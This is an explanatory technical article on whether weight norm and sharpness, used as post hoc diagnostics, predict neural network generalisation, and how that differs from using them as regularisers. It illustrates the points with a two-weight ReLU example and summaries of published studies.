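# Post hoc diagnostics and in-training regularisation of neural networks: what each can and cannot tell a practitioner

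## Measuring a finished network and changing it during training

A post hoc diagnostic is a number computed on a neural network after training to learn something about the network. A regulariser is a term or procedure added to training to favour some networks over others. The same quantity can fill both roles. For example, the overall size of a network's weights can be measured after training with a few lines of code, and a penalty on that size is one of the most common regularisers. But a quantity's success in one role is often poor evidence that it will succeed in the other, as a network with only two weights can show.

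### Training and the three sets of data

A neural network is a function that turns an input (an image, say) into an output (a guess at what the image shows). Its behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its weights, written together as w. A toy network has a handful of them and a large language model has billions. Training is the search for good values. It needs a loss L(w), a number that is high when the network's outputs on the training examples are wrong and low when they are right. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient ∇L(w), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way:

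w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Most training estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes less computation than using the full dataset and adds noise to the estimate. This is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). One pass through the training data is an epoch, and a saved copy of the weights is a checkpoint.

A network can have a low training loss and still do badly on new examples. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. Nobody can compute the loss on all the data a network might receive, so practitioners estimate it on test examples that they keep out of training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains why this estimate is sound. The network does not depend on the test examples, so measuring its error on them amounts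 to estimating an average. The training loss is not a sound estimate of the loss on new data, because the weights were fitted to the training examples.

A network can have a small gap and still perform badly. One that guesses at random does equally badly on training data and new data, so its gap is close to zero. The gap is about equal to the loss on new data only when the training loss is near zero.

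Practitioners usually split the data three ways. They use training data to fit the weights, validation data to choose between models or settings such as the learning rate, and test data to measure the chosen model. Strictly, held-out data are examples that played no part in fitting or choosing, so validation data are no longer held out once someone uses them to choose. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, and the textbook says that the accuracies it reports for its own experiments are really validation accuracies. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson in the company's machine learning course, adds that validation and test sets both "wear out", meaning that a good score becomes less informative as people base more decisions on the same examples.

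### Two questions about one quantity

Write a post hoc diagnostic as D(w). It takes fixed weights and returns a number. Some diagnostics need only the weights, while others also need examples to run through the network. A regulariser in its commonest form changes what training minimises, from L(w) to

L(w) + cR(w)

where R(w) is the quantity to keep small and c, the penalty coefficient, sets how strongly it weighs against the main loss. With c at zero this is ordinary training. As c grows, training accepts a worse fit in exchange for a smaller R.

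Diagnosis and regularisation are easy to confuse when R and D are the same quantity. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separate two questions about such a quantity, using the squared weight norm ‖w‖² (the sum of all the squared weights) as an example. The diagnostic question is whether a smaller norm is consistently associated with better generalisation across many trained models. The regularisation question is whether penalising the norm during training gives a better model in one particular setting.

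Diagnostics and regularisation penalties call for different experiments. To test a diagnostic D, one looks for an association between D and performance on new data. This involves collecting finished networks, which may differ in width, learning rate or optimiser, and checking whether their order by D matches their order by performance. Testing a penalty requires an intervention, in which one trains the same network with and without the penalty, holds everything else constant, and compares the results.

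Szolnoky, Andersson and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Regularisation for Neural Networks Through Model Gradient Similarity*, ran both kinds of experiment on one metric, which is based on how far a training step on one example also changes the network's output on another. They first tracked the metric while training networks under a range of standard regularisers, without using it to influence training. On a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with deliberately wrong labels, slower growth in the metric was associated with better final test accuracy. They then added the metric to the loss as a penalty, and on the same problem that penalty alone kept test accuracy stable to the end of training. The tracking result would not have established that the penalty works. It is also fairly weak evidence that the metric is a useful diagnostic, because it covers only a handful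 of regularisers on one architecture at a time.

Cheng and colleagues argue that a quantity that explains generalisation across many models should generally make a promising regulariser, though not always the best one. This is reasonable but not certain, since a measure can lose its value once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). They expect much less from the reverse inference, because a penalty can work well in certain settings while the quantity it penalises explains little across a wider population of models. This can happen in at least two ways, and the weight norm illustrates both. The quantity may not be comparable between networks, or the penalty may help by some route other than the quantity's final value.

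### A network with two weights

Take the network

f(x) = w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)

where ReLU, a standard building block, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Give it the weights (w₁, w₂) = (2, 2). For x = 3 the inner product is 6, and the output is 12. Now give it the weights (8, 0.5). The inner product is 24, and the output is again 12. For a negative x both networks return zero. They agree on every possible input, because for positive w₁ the output is just w₁w₂ · ReLU(x), and the product is 4 in both cases.

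The weight pairs (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) compute the same function, but their squared norms are 4 + 4 = 8 and 64 + 0.25 = 64.25. For any positive α, the pair (2α, 2/α) also computes this function, with squared norm 4α² + 4/α². The smallest value is 8, at α = 1, and there is no largest. Changing the weights in this way is called a function-preserving rescaling.

Ranking networks by squared norm can also put the worse one first. Suppose the data follow 4 · ReLU(x). The network (8, 0.5) is then perfect, but its squared norm is 64.25. A network with both weights equal to √5 has a squared norm of only 10, yet it computes 5 · ReLU(x), which is wrong for every positive input.

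Larger networks can be rescaled in far more ways. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) shows that the symmetry arises at every hidden ReLU neuron and involves all the weights leading into and out of it. A layer of a thousand such neurons therefore has a thousand scaling factors that can change without affecting any prediction. A measure immune to rescaling is not necessarily a good one. Cheng and colleagues treat immunity as desirable but not required, since rescaling is only one way that different weights can give the same function.

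### What weight decay does to the two weights

Weight decay is the regulariser that penalises the squared norm: training minimises L(w) + c‖w‖². The gradient of the penalty is 2cw, so besides the usual step each update multiplies every weight by 1 − 2cη, a number slightly below one. Hence the name. (Many papers write the penalty as (λ/2)‖w‖², so that λ = 2c. With optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately, shrinking the weights directly is no longer the same as adding the penalty to the loss, and coefficients from different papers are often not comparable.)

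Among all the pairs whose product is 4, the penalty is lowest at (2, 2). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove the general statement, which they call the Neural Balance Theorem, in *PathProx*. If a network's weights have the smallest sum of squares of any weights that represent the same function, then the incoming and outgoing weights have the same norm at every unit that permits rescaling. If the norms differed at such a unit, rescaling it could lower the sum without changing the function, so the sum would not have been the smallest.

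That describes the destination. The two-weight network also shows how training gets there. Let p = w₁w₂, let L′(p) be the slope of the loss in p, and suppose the steps are very small. Without a penalty, w₁ changes at the rate −w₂L′(p) and w₂ at the rate −w₁L′(p). Both squares, w₁² and w₂², therefore change at the rate −2w₁w₂L′(p), and the difference between them never moves. A network that starts out lopsided stays lopsided. With the penalty, each weight also shrinks at the rate 2c times its own size. The loss terms still cancel, and the difference dies away:

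w₁² − w₂² = (starting difference) × e^(−4ct)

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law, e^(−2λt) in the λ convention, for every neuron of a two-layer ReLU network.

Some numbers help. The pair (8, 0.5) starts with a difference of 63.75. With c = 0.01, after 100 units of time (a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.1), the factor is e^(−4), about 0.018, and the difference is down to about 1.2. What this does to the norm follows from an identity:

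(w₁² + w₂²)² = (w₁² − w₂²)² + 4(w₁w₂)²

If the data keep the product near 4, the squared norm has fallen from 64.25 to about 8.1. Once the difference reaches zero, the squared norm equals 2|w₁w₂|, which depends only on the function. The norm is therefore a poor measure for comparing arbitrary networks but a much better one for comparing networks that have trained long enough with weight decay, which removes the part of the norm that doesn't depend on the function. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why the plain norm tracked generalisation well in some of their experiments with SGD and weight decay.

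The balancing result extends somewhat beyond the toy case. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) reports that the quantities conserved by unpenalised training also vanish at the optimum under weight decay, both for linear networks and for cross-entropy classification layers. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) finds that the noise in SGD can also drive the same difference to zero without any penalty. In a real run, it may be hard to tell whether weight decay or SGD noise caused the balancing.

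### Why a useful penalty may explain little

Even without the scaling problem, the norm can fail as a diagnostic while weight decay succeeds. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained the image classifier ResNet18 on subsets of 10,000 to 5 million images from a large collection, using the same number of training steps each time. Weight decay helped at both ends of the range. In another experiment, they used weight decay with different initial learning rates, then lowered the rate to a common value. Several runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same penalised objective, but different test errors, so these networks could not have been distinguished by their norms.

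They argue that weight decay works by changing the course of training. By keeping the weights from growing, it stops the loss from approaching zero, which preserves the noise in SGD, and the noise then steers training towards networks that generalise better. They conclude that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", which is a stronger claim than the experiment requires. The matching runs show that the final norm does not determine the test error, which is enough for the diagnostic question, but the account of the noise rests partly on what the paper calls a conjecture.

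The effect of regularisation also depends on the setting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares language models trained with a standard weight decay of 0.1 and a strong one of 1.0. Strong decay cut the fitted overfitting coefficient by about 70% when training repeated the same data, but raised the loss at every compute budget when each example was used only once. The best value also depends on the length of training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), the best value by validation loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.0 across four models trained on 20 tokens (pieces of text) per weight. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, the default of 0.1 beat the larger values tested.

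The best weight decay also depends on model size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, with repeated data, the best value was 3.2 for a model with 1.4 billion weights and 1.6 for one with 300 million. The paper warns that someone who skipped this tuning could wrongly conclude that larger models are worse. For the same reason, testing any diagnostic on a population of badly tuned networks can lead to wrong conclusions about the diagnostic.

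### Choosing a model and steering a run

Practitioners routinely use diagnostics in two ways that fall between only measuring a network and adding a penalty during training. They choose among finished models based on a diagnostic's value, or change the settings of a run in response to it.

Choosing a checkpoint changes no weights, only which network is kept. It is attractive when labels are scarce. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses geometric measures of an image classifier's internal representations to choose checkpoints for data unlike its training data, without labels from the new data. Selecting by a measure called torsion gave the checkpoint from epoch 199, which was also the best available, at 89.75% accuracy. Selecting by curvature alone gave epoch 60, at 71.25%. If epoch 199 was the last, as the numbering suggests, always keeping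 the final checkpoint would have done just as well. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes that rule as a baseline. It also fixes every choice before evaluating on independent test items, which matters because the best of fifty scores is partly luck.

Unlike a measurement of a finished network, a quantity used to steer training affects the weights. Early stopping, for example, ends training once a validation score has failed to improve for a set number of epochs. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared early stopping with choosing a checkpoint after a full run, on 26 tabular datasets and two image collections. After a full run, choosing by the metric of interest, such as accuracy, often did as well as choosing by a validation loss, or better. When the same score also decided when to stop, the ranking of the criteria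 changed substantially, and accuracy-type metrics could do worse. The stopping rule ended a run after 20 epochs without strict improvement. A likely reason for the change is that accuracy moves in jumps, so it can easily stay flat that long while the network is still improving.

*AlphaDecay* (He, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) adjusts weight decay during training, using a spectral exponent computed for each weight matrix of a language model every 500 steps. The exponent is the slope of a power law fitted to the large eigenvalues of the matrix multiplied by its own transpose. Matrices with high exponents received stronger decay, up to five times the base value, and those with low exponents received weaker decay. For a model of 135 million weights, validation perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 24.60 without decay, 23.14 with uniform decay and 22.55 with the adjustment.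 The adjustment therefore helped in this setting, but the result is weaker evidence for the exponent as a diagnostic, because adjusting decay by the size of the gradients gave 22.71, most of the same gain over uniform decay. The method is also designed to even out the exponents, so even exponents after training are not independent evidence of the model's quality.

Ordered by how far the quantity reaches into training, the four uses are these:

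| Use | What it changes | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a finished network | Nothing in the network | Whatever D requires, sometimes none; to learn whether D predicts anything, test results for many trained models |
| Choosing among finished models | Which network is kept | D for every candidate, on validation data if it needs examples; fresh test data for the winner |
| Adjusting training settings | The course of the run, and so the weights | D at intervals during training, on training or validation data; fresh test data, and a run without the adjustment for comparison |
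| Penalising the quantity | The objective, and so every step | R on the training data if it needs examples; validation data to set c; fresh test data, and a run without the penalty for comparison |

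## Measuring sharpness and testing whether it predicts test error

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights move a little. Researchers have proposed it as a diagnostic since the 1990s. The intuition is that the loss on new data, plotted against the weights, should look like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. A small shift should raise the loss less in a flat network than in a sharp one, so flat networks should generalise better. This idea has inspired training methods such as sharpness-aware minimisation, but sharpness has a mixed record as a predictor of how well trained networks generalise. The results depend heavily on how one computes sharpness and which networks one compares.

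### Computing the curvature

Suppose the two-weight network from the previous section trains on a single example, x = 1 with target 4, and the loss is half the squared error. For positive w₁ the loss is

L(w) = ½(w₁w₂ − 4)²

Both (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) reach zero loss. The slope at each minimum is zero in every direction, so the curvature determines how fast the loss rises nearby. The Hessian matrix H describes this curvature. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A small step v away from the minimum raises the loss by about ½vᵀHv.

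Practitioners usually reduce H to one number. The top eigenvalue is the largest curvature in any direction. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, equals the sum of all the eigenvalues, so it reflects the curvature in every direction.

Wherever w₁w₂ = 4, the two-weight network's Hessian has w₂² and w₁² on its diagonal and 4 in both off-diagonal entries. One eigenvalue is zero because the loss stays at zero along the curve w₁w₂ = 4. The other, which is the sharpness, is w₁² + w₂². It equals 8 at (2, 2) and 64.25 at (8, 0.5). In this network, sharpness happens to equal the squared norm of the weights, so when weight decay pulls (8, 0.5) towards (2, 2), it also reduces sharpness while barely changing what the network computes.

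Nobody writes out H for a real network. With 11 million weights, about the size of ResNet18, it would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. The standard methods need only the product of H with a vector v, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w)] / ε

for a small ε. That takes two gradient computations, and automatic differentiation gives the exact product at a similar cost. At (8, 0.5), take v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.01. The gradient is zero at the minimum and (0.0025, 0.04005) at (8.01, 0.5), so the estimate is (0.25, 4.005). The exact answer is (0.25, 4), the first column of H.

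We can find the top eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H, because the vector's component along the steepest direction grows fastest. Starting from (1, 0), the first product is (0.25, 4) and the second is (16.0625, 257), which is 64.25 times the first. Two products are enough for the toy network because its H has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Lanczos iteration is a more efficient version for large networks. It keeps all the vectors it produces and finds the steepest direction within the space they span by computing the top eigenvector of a small matrix with one row per step.

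Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace by averaging zᵀHz over many random vectors z, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal chance. The off-diagonal terms cancel on average, leaving the sum of the diagonal entries. At (8, 0.5), the vector (1, 1) gives 72.25 and (1, −1) gives 56.25, and their average is the exact trace, 64.25. In a large network the average is only approximate, and halving its error takes four times as many draws.

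### The rescaling objection

The top eigenvalues of 8 and 64.25 belong to two networks that compute the same function. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) turned this into a general objection to using sharpness to predict test error. Multiplying one ReLU layer by a positive factor α and dividing the next by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the curvature within the first layer by α² and multiplies the curvature within the second by α². Any minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has equivalents with arbitrarily large top eigenvalues. So if some network generalises better than yours, rescaling can make it sharper than yours without changing its test error.

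Other definitions of sharpness also have problems. Ignoring a few steep directions doesn't help, because in deeper networks the same trick can raise many eigenvalues together. An older definition uses the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low, but that volume is infinite for every minimum, so it can't be used to compare them. In the two-weight network, the low-loss region is a strip around the curve w₁w₂ = 4, which extends to infinity and doesn't narrow fast enough for its area to be finite.

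The argument shows that these networks exist, but training may never reach most of them. A run from an ordinary starting point is unlikely to end at (8000, 0.0005). Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima training does find, earlier studies saw flatter ones generalise better. They show that plain sharpness is not a property of the function a network computes, but it could still predict test error in some population of trained networks.

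The usual fix is to measure each perturbation relative to the size of the weight. Multiplying every entry Hᵢⱼ by |wᵢ| and |wⱼ| gives the adaptive Hessian. In the two-weight network, all four entries become 16 and the top eigenvalue becomes 32 at both (2, 2) and (8, 0.5). This works because changing either weight by 10% changes the product by 10%, however unequal the two weights are. The scaling adds almost no computation, since it only requires multiplying v elementwise by the weight sizes before the Hessian-vector product and multiplying the result by them afterwards.

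*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of sharpness is unchanged by any rescaling of the weights that preserves the network's function, including in networks with normalisation layers. In transformers, one of these rescalings preserves the function only approximately, because the activation function is not quite a ReLU. This sharpness still depends on the scale of the outputs. Once a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying its last layer by a constant above one makes it more confident without changing its predictions, and both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness fall towards zero. Dividing each example's outputs by their standard deviation across the classes removes this dependence on scale.

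Weight scaling does not answer a broader form of the objection. Dinh and colleagues point out that one can describe the same family of functions with entirely different parameters, and a suitable choice of parametrisation makes a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp. Comparing sharpness makes sense only between networks with the same parametrisation.

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, achieve invariance differently. They divide the Hessian eigenvalues of one layer by their sum, which cancels the scale, and measure how uneven the resulting shares are. With the index of their formula set to 2, the measure is the logarithm of the sum of the squared shares. Two equal eigenvalues score −0.69, and a 90:10 split scores −0.20, which counts as sharper. They report a strong and consistent correlation between the measure and generalisation. However, the measure does not change if every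 eigenvalue in the layer grows a hundredfold, even though small perturbations then raise the loss a hundred times as much.

### Sharpness at a finite scale

The Hessian describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the weights. An alternative is to perturb the weights by a definite amount and see what happens to the loss. Cheng and colleagues define a finite-scale version of the trace:

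E[L(w + σ|w|δ) − L(w)] / σ²

Here each weight has its own random δ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ sets the scale. With σ = 0.5, a typical weight moves by half its own size. As σ shrinks to zero, the quantity approaches half the trace of the adaptive Hessian.

For the two-weight network, the expectation is 16 + 8σ². It approaches 16, half of 32, as σ approaches 0, and equals 18 at σ = 0.5. Both values are the same for weights (2, 2) and (8, 0.5), so the finite-scale version keeps the invariance.

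The top eigenvalue also has a finite-scale version, which is the maximum of [L(w + σ|w|v) + L(w − σ|w|v) − 2L(w)] / σ² over directions v of length one, where L is the loss. Cheng and colleagues search for the maximising direction by improving a set of trial directions with gradient ascent. Andriushchenko and colleagues use a related worst-case measure, the largest rise in loss that any perturbation within a given relative radius can cause. They search for that perturbation on small batches of training data and typically need about 20 gradient steps.

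All of these measures need labelled training examples, because all of them use the training loss. Their costs differ:

| Measure | Main computation |
|---|---|
| Top eigenvalue of H | One Hessian-vector product per Lanczos step, each costing about as much as two gradients |
| Trace of H | One Hessian-vector product per random vector |
| Finite-scale trace | One evaluation of the loss per random perturbation, with no gradients |
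| Worst-case or finite-scale top eigenvalue | One or more gradients per search step, and a risk of missing the worst direction |

A fair comparison also requires measuring sharpness on the same examples for every network, without random augmentation (crops, flips and other changes to the images), because changing the data changes the loss surface.

### How to test a diagnostic on many networks

To test sharpness as a diagnostic, researchers train networks with different hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and batch size. They then rank the networks by sharpness and by test error, and compare the two rankings. A common score is Kendall's τ. To compute it, they count the pairs of networks that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the pairs put in opposite orders, and divide the difference by the total number of pairs. The score is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly, −1 when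 one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated.

τ depends heavily on which pairs of networks are compared. For example, three networks trained without data augmentation might have sharpness 1, 2 and 3 and test errors of 8%, 9% and 10%, while three trained with augmentation have sharpness 4, 5 and 6 and test errors of 4%, 5% and 6%. Within each group, sharpness ranks the networks correctly by test error, so τ is 1. But all nine comparisons between the groups are wrong, so τ for all six networks is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. A practitioner could use this measure to choose a learning rate with the augmentation fixed, but using it to decide whether to augment would lead to the wrong choice.

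A measure can also look good only because it reflects one influential hyperparameter. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, consider a measure that orders networks perfectly by depth and otherwise orders them at random. Across all the networks in their study, this measure would have a τ of 0.362. To detect such measures, they also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter, then average over the groups and then over the hyperparameters. The depth measure scores only 0.11 on this controlled version.

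"Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them" (Jiang et al., 2020) was the first large study of whether such measures predict generalisation. It tested more than 40 measures on more than 10,000 convolutional networks, built around a grid of seven hyperparameters with three values each. The researchers trained the networks to about the same cross-entropy loss, 0.01, because otherwise the training loss itself could predict which networks generalise. They also merged the batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, into the neighbouring weights before measuring. This was a precaution, because rescaling the weights can change a network's measured sharpness without changing its outputs.

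Sharpness measures did best. The leading one was based on how large a worst-case perturbation, relative to the weights, a network could tolerate before its training error reached 10%. Its controlled score was 0.516, while the true generalisation gap with random noise of two percentage points added would have scored 0.487. On the uncontrolled τ, the noisy gap scored much higher than the sharpness measure, 0.714 to 0.484. The plain weight norm had a controlled score of 0.052. A measure from a well-known theoretical bound, built on the largest singular value of each layer, scored −0.434, which means it tended to rank networks in the wrong order.

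An average can hide settings where a measure always fails. Suppose a measure orders networks correctly in nine comparisons out of ten, and the tenth is always the step from depth 4 to depth 5. Its average error is 10%, but it is useless for choosing between those depths. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) therefore looked at the worst case. The study took pairs of settings that differed in one respect, trained ten networks with different random seeds for each setting, and recorded how often each of 24 measures predicted the wrong direction of change. Every measure was wrong every time for at least one pair of settings.

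That criterion is severe, since a measure can fail because of a single bad pair among hundreds. The results for each setting are more useful to a practitioner. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. Norm-based measures did best for changes in the learning rate, and every measure did poorly for changes in depth and width. Width was difficult partly because changing it usually made little difference to generalisation. After Dziugaite and colleagues removed comparisons in which that difference was small relative to random variation, only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained. Studies that keep such comparisons are scoring measures partly on noise.

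### When sharpness reflects the training settings

The early populations were fairly small convolutional networks trained on small images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more varied models, and the relationship mostly disappeared. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds. On one test of grammatical inference, the copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but no correlation with sharpness exceeded 0.04.

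To check whether architecture, dataset size or incomplete training might explain the failure, they went back to small images and trained 200 ResNet18 networks and 200 vision transformers, keeping those with at most 1% training error. Among the ResNets, sharpness correlated strongly with test error within each group that had the same augmentation settings. Across groups, τ was 0.30 with output normalisation and −0.36 without it. The six imaginary networks above show the same pattern. The transformers didn't show a strong positive correlation even within groups.

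Sharpness did fall as the learning rate rose, especially within groups. For plain curvature, this is because the learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle at. Near a minimum with curvature λ, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, so the steps overshoot by more and more if λ is above 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 40, so gradient descent can settle at (2, 2), where the top eigenvalue is 8, but not at (8, 0.5), where it is 64.25.

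A correlation between sharpness and test error may therefore only reflect a correlation between learning rate and test error. When people train image classifiers from scratch, higher learning rates often help, so flatter networks appear to generalise better. Fine-tuning can reverse this. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model pre-trained on a very large dataset. Higher learning rates damaged the features CLIP had already learned, and the flatter models had higher error on images unlike the fine-tuning data. Someone who had validated sharpness on networks trained from scratch would have chosen the worse models.

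Perhaps no single definition of sharpness works for all data. Using a simple model that can be solved by hand, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that an average-case measure suits problems where only a few inputs matter, while a worst-case measure suits problems where many inputs matter about equally. Across 200 such models trained on a problem where only a few inputs matter, the two measures could even give opposite trends.

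### Sharpness paired with complexity

Cheng and colleagues (June 2026) suggest that some of these failures come from relying on a single number. They start from PAC-Bayes bounds, theorems that give an upper limit on the test loss of a randomly perturbed network. In the simplest version, the limit depends on the average training loss after the perturbation, which grows with sharpness, and on a complexity term, ‖w‖²/2σ², which grows as the weights move away from zero. A flat network may therefore still generalise badly if it is complex. Cheng and colleagues keep the two quantities separate. Jiang and colleagues had earlier tested measures that combine them by a fixed formula, and these scored only 0.360 and 0.398.

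They use four measures of sharpness: the trace and the top eigenvalue of the adaptive Hessian, and the finite-scale version of each. They pair each with four measures of complexity, making sixteen pairs:

- The parameter norm is the plain weight norm, ‖w‖.
- The function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of examples, after subtracting each example's average output across the classes.
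- The path norm multiplies the weights along every route from input to output, squares the products, adds them up and takes the square root.
- The spectral norm product multiplies together the largest singular values of the layers.

Of the parameter norm, the path norm and the spectral norm product, only the parameter norm changes when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves the network's function unchanged. In the two-weight network, the path norm and the spectral norm product are both 4 at (2, 2) and at (8, 0.5).

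To score a pair of measures without a formula for combining them, Cheng and colleagues consider only those pairs of networks where one network is both flatter and less complex than the other. It should then have the smaller generalisation gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these comparisons in which it has the larger gap. Here is an invented example:

| Network | Sharpness | Complexity | Generalisation gap |
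|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0.30 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0.28 |

Four networks make six pairs. B is flatter than C but more complex, so that pair is excluded. In four of the other five pairs (A and B, A and C, A and D, C and D), the flatter, less complex network has the smaller gap, as expected. B is flatter and less complex than D but has the larger gap, so the failure rate is 1/5, or 20%. Random measures would give about 50%.

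For each of twelve combinations of architecture, optimiser and dataset, they trained at least 48 networks with varying learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left at least 24 in each case. They also pooled networks from several combinations. These are some of the contradiction rates for the trace, with σ = 0.5 as the large scale:

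| Population | Function norm, infinitesimal scale | Function norm, large scale | Parameter norm, infinitesimal scale | Parameter norm, large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 1.2% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, SGD | 4.1% | 1.5% | 49.5% | 3.4% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 44.1% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 40.6% | 9.4% | 39.8% | 7.0% |
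| Vision transformer without layer normalisation, AdamW | 16.7% | 12.8% | 24.5% | 39.5% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, SGD | 27.7% | 31.3% | 51.0% | 40.0% |
| Four architectures pooled, SGD | 4.1% | 2.1% | 65.6% | 29.9% |

The scale of the perturbation often made a large difference. For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, moving from infinitesimal to large-scale sharpness cut the rate from 49.5% to 3.4% when sharpness was paired with the parameter norm. The choice between the trace and the top eigenvalue usually mattered much less.

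These rates can make a pair of measures look better than it is, because they leave out every comparison on which the two disagree. The share left out can be calculated from the paper's results for single measures. In the same ResNet18 population, large-scale sharpness alone misorders 19.1% of all pairs of networks, and the parameter norm alone misorders 36.4%. Let a be the share of pairs on which the two measures agree. Both are wrong on 0.034a of all pairs. Exactly one is wrong whenever they disagree, so 1 − a = 0.191 + 0.364 − 2(0.034a), which gives a ≈ 0.48. The 3.4% error rate therefore applies to slightly less than half of the comparisons, and the method gives no order for the rest. If sharpness is paired with the function norm instead, the method orders about two thirds of the comparisons.

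The larger scale still predicts better without this filtering. Infinitesimal sharpness alone misorders 63.4% of all pairs in that population, which is worse than guessing, while sharpness at the large scale misorders 19.1%.

In the pooled population of 152 networks (ResNet18 and VGG13, with and without batch normalisation), the function norm accounts for most of the predictive success. It misorders 12.0% of all pairs by itself, while large-scale sharpness misorders 36.1%. That explains why combining sharpness with the function norm gives a rate of about 2%, while combining it with the parameter norm, which is hard to compare between architectures, gives 30%. Sharpness seems to refine the order among similar networks more than it helps to compare different kinds.

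Generalisation in WideResNet without batch normalisation remains unexplained. The best pair of measures reached 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% the function norm achieved alone. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would help or whether generalisation depends on some additional factor in this case.

### Choosing the perturbation scale

Much depends on σ, so a rule for choosing it would be useful. Cheng and colleagues compare several scales and use 0.5 for their main results, but they don't derive that value or choose it on one set of networks and confirm it on another. The same value worked for residual networks, VGG networks and vision transformers, and with two optimisers, which is some evidence that it transfers. A clear exception is the vision transformer without layer normalisation, paired with the parameter norm, for which the large scale raised the contradiction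 rate from 24.5% to 39.5%.

A σ of 0.5 is also a very large perturbation. A weight changes sign when δ falls below −2, which happens 2.3% of the time, or for about 250,000 weights in a network of 11 million. At this scale, the measure reflects how well the network survives heavy noise more than it reflects curvature. For the finite-scale top eigenvalue, the same value barely moves most weights, because v has length one across all the weights together.

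A toy calculation suggests that 0.5 may not transfer between networks of different depths. Replace the two weights with a chain of K weights whose product is 4, and keep the same loss. The finite-scale trace becomes

8[(1 + σ²)^K − 1] / σ²

which tends to 8K as σ shrinks. With two weights, the value at σ = 0.5 is 18, close to the limit of 16. With twenty, it is about 2,740, against a limit of 160. The noise compounds from layer to layer, so the same σ is a mild disturbance in a shallow chain and a violent one in a deep chain. Real networks have normalisation, shortcuts between layers and many weights per layer, all of which may soften the effect, but there is little reason to expect one σ to suit every architecture.

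Jiang and colleagues searched for the σ that raised each network's training error to 10%, rather than fixing σ in advance, and used that value as the measure. This adjusts to depth automatically, though someone still has to choose the 10%. With either approach, the safe procedure is to choose the scale on one population of networks and test that same scale on another. Trying several scales and reporting the best one on the same networks will overstate how well sharpness predicts test error.

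### Using a measure that has passed the test

If sharpness has correctly ranked several dozen ResNets with different learning rates and batch sizes by test error, it is reasonable to use it to rank other ResNets from the same grid, trained on the same data to the same loss. As the CLIP results show, that success is much weaker evidence that sharpness will correctly rank networks that have a different architecture or started from pre-trained weights. A single sharpness value, such as 32, is almost meaningless for an unfamiliar network because there is no absolute scale for judging it.

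A good ranking doesn't show that flatness causes good generalisation either. Plain sharpness fails the most direct causal test, because rescaling can raise it from 8 to 64.25 without changing the test error. Dziugaite and colleagues give a similar example for norms. The norm of the weights that a support vector machine (a classic linear classifier) finds can bound its error, because the norm reflects how well the data separate. But multiplying those weights by ten afterwards changes no classification, so the norm, which results from the data and the algorithm, predicts the error without causing it.

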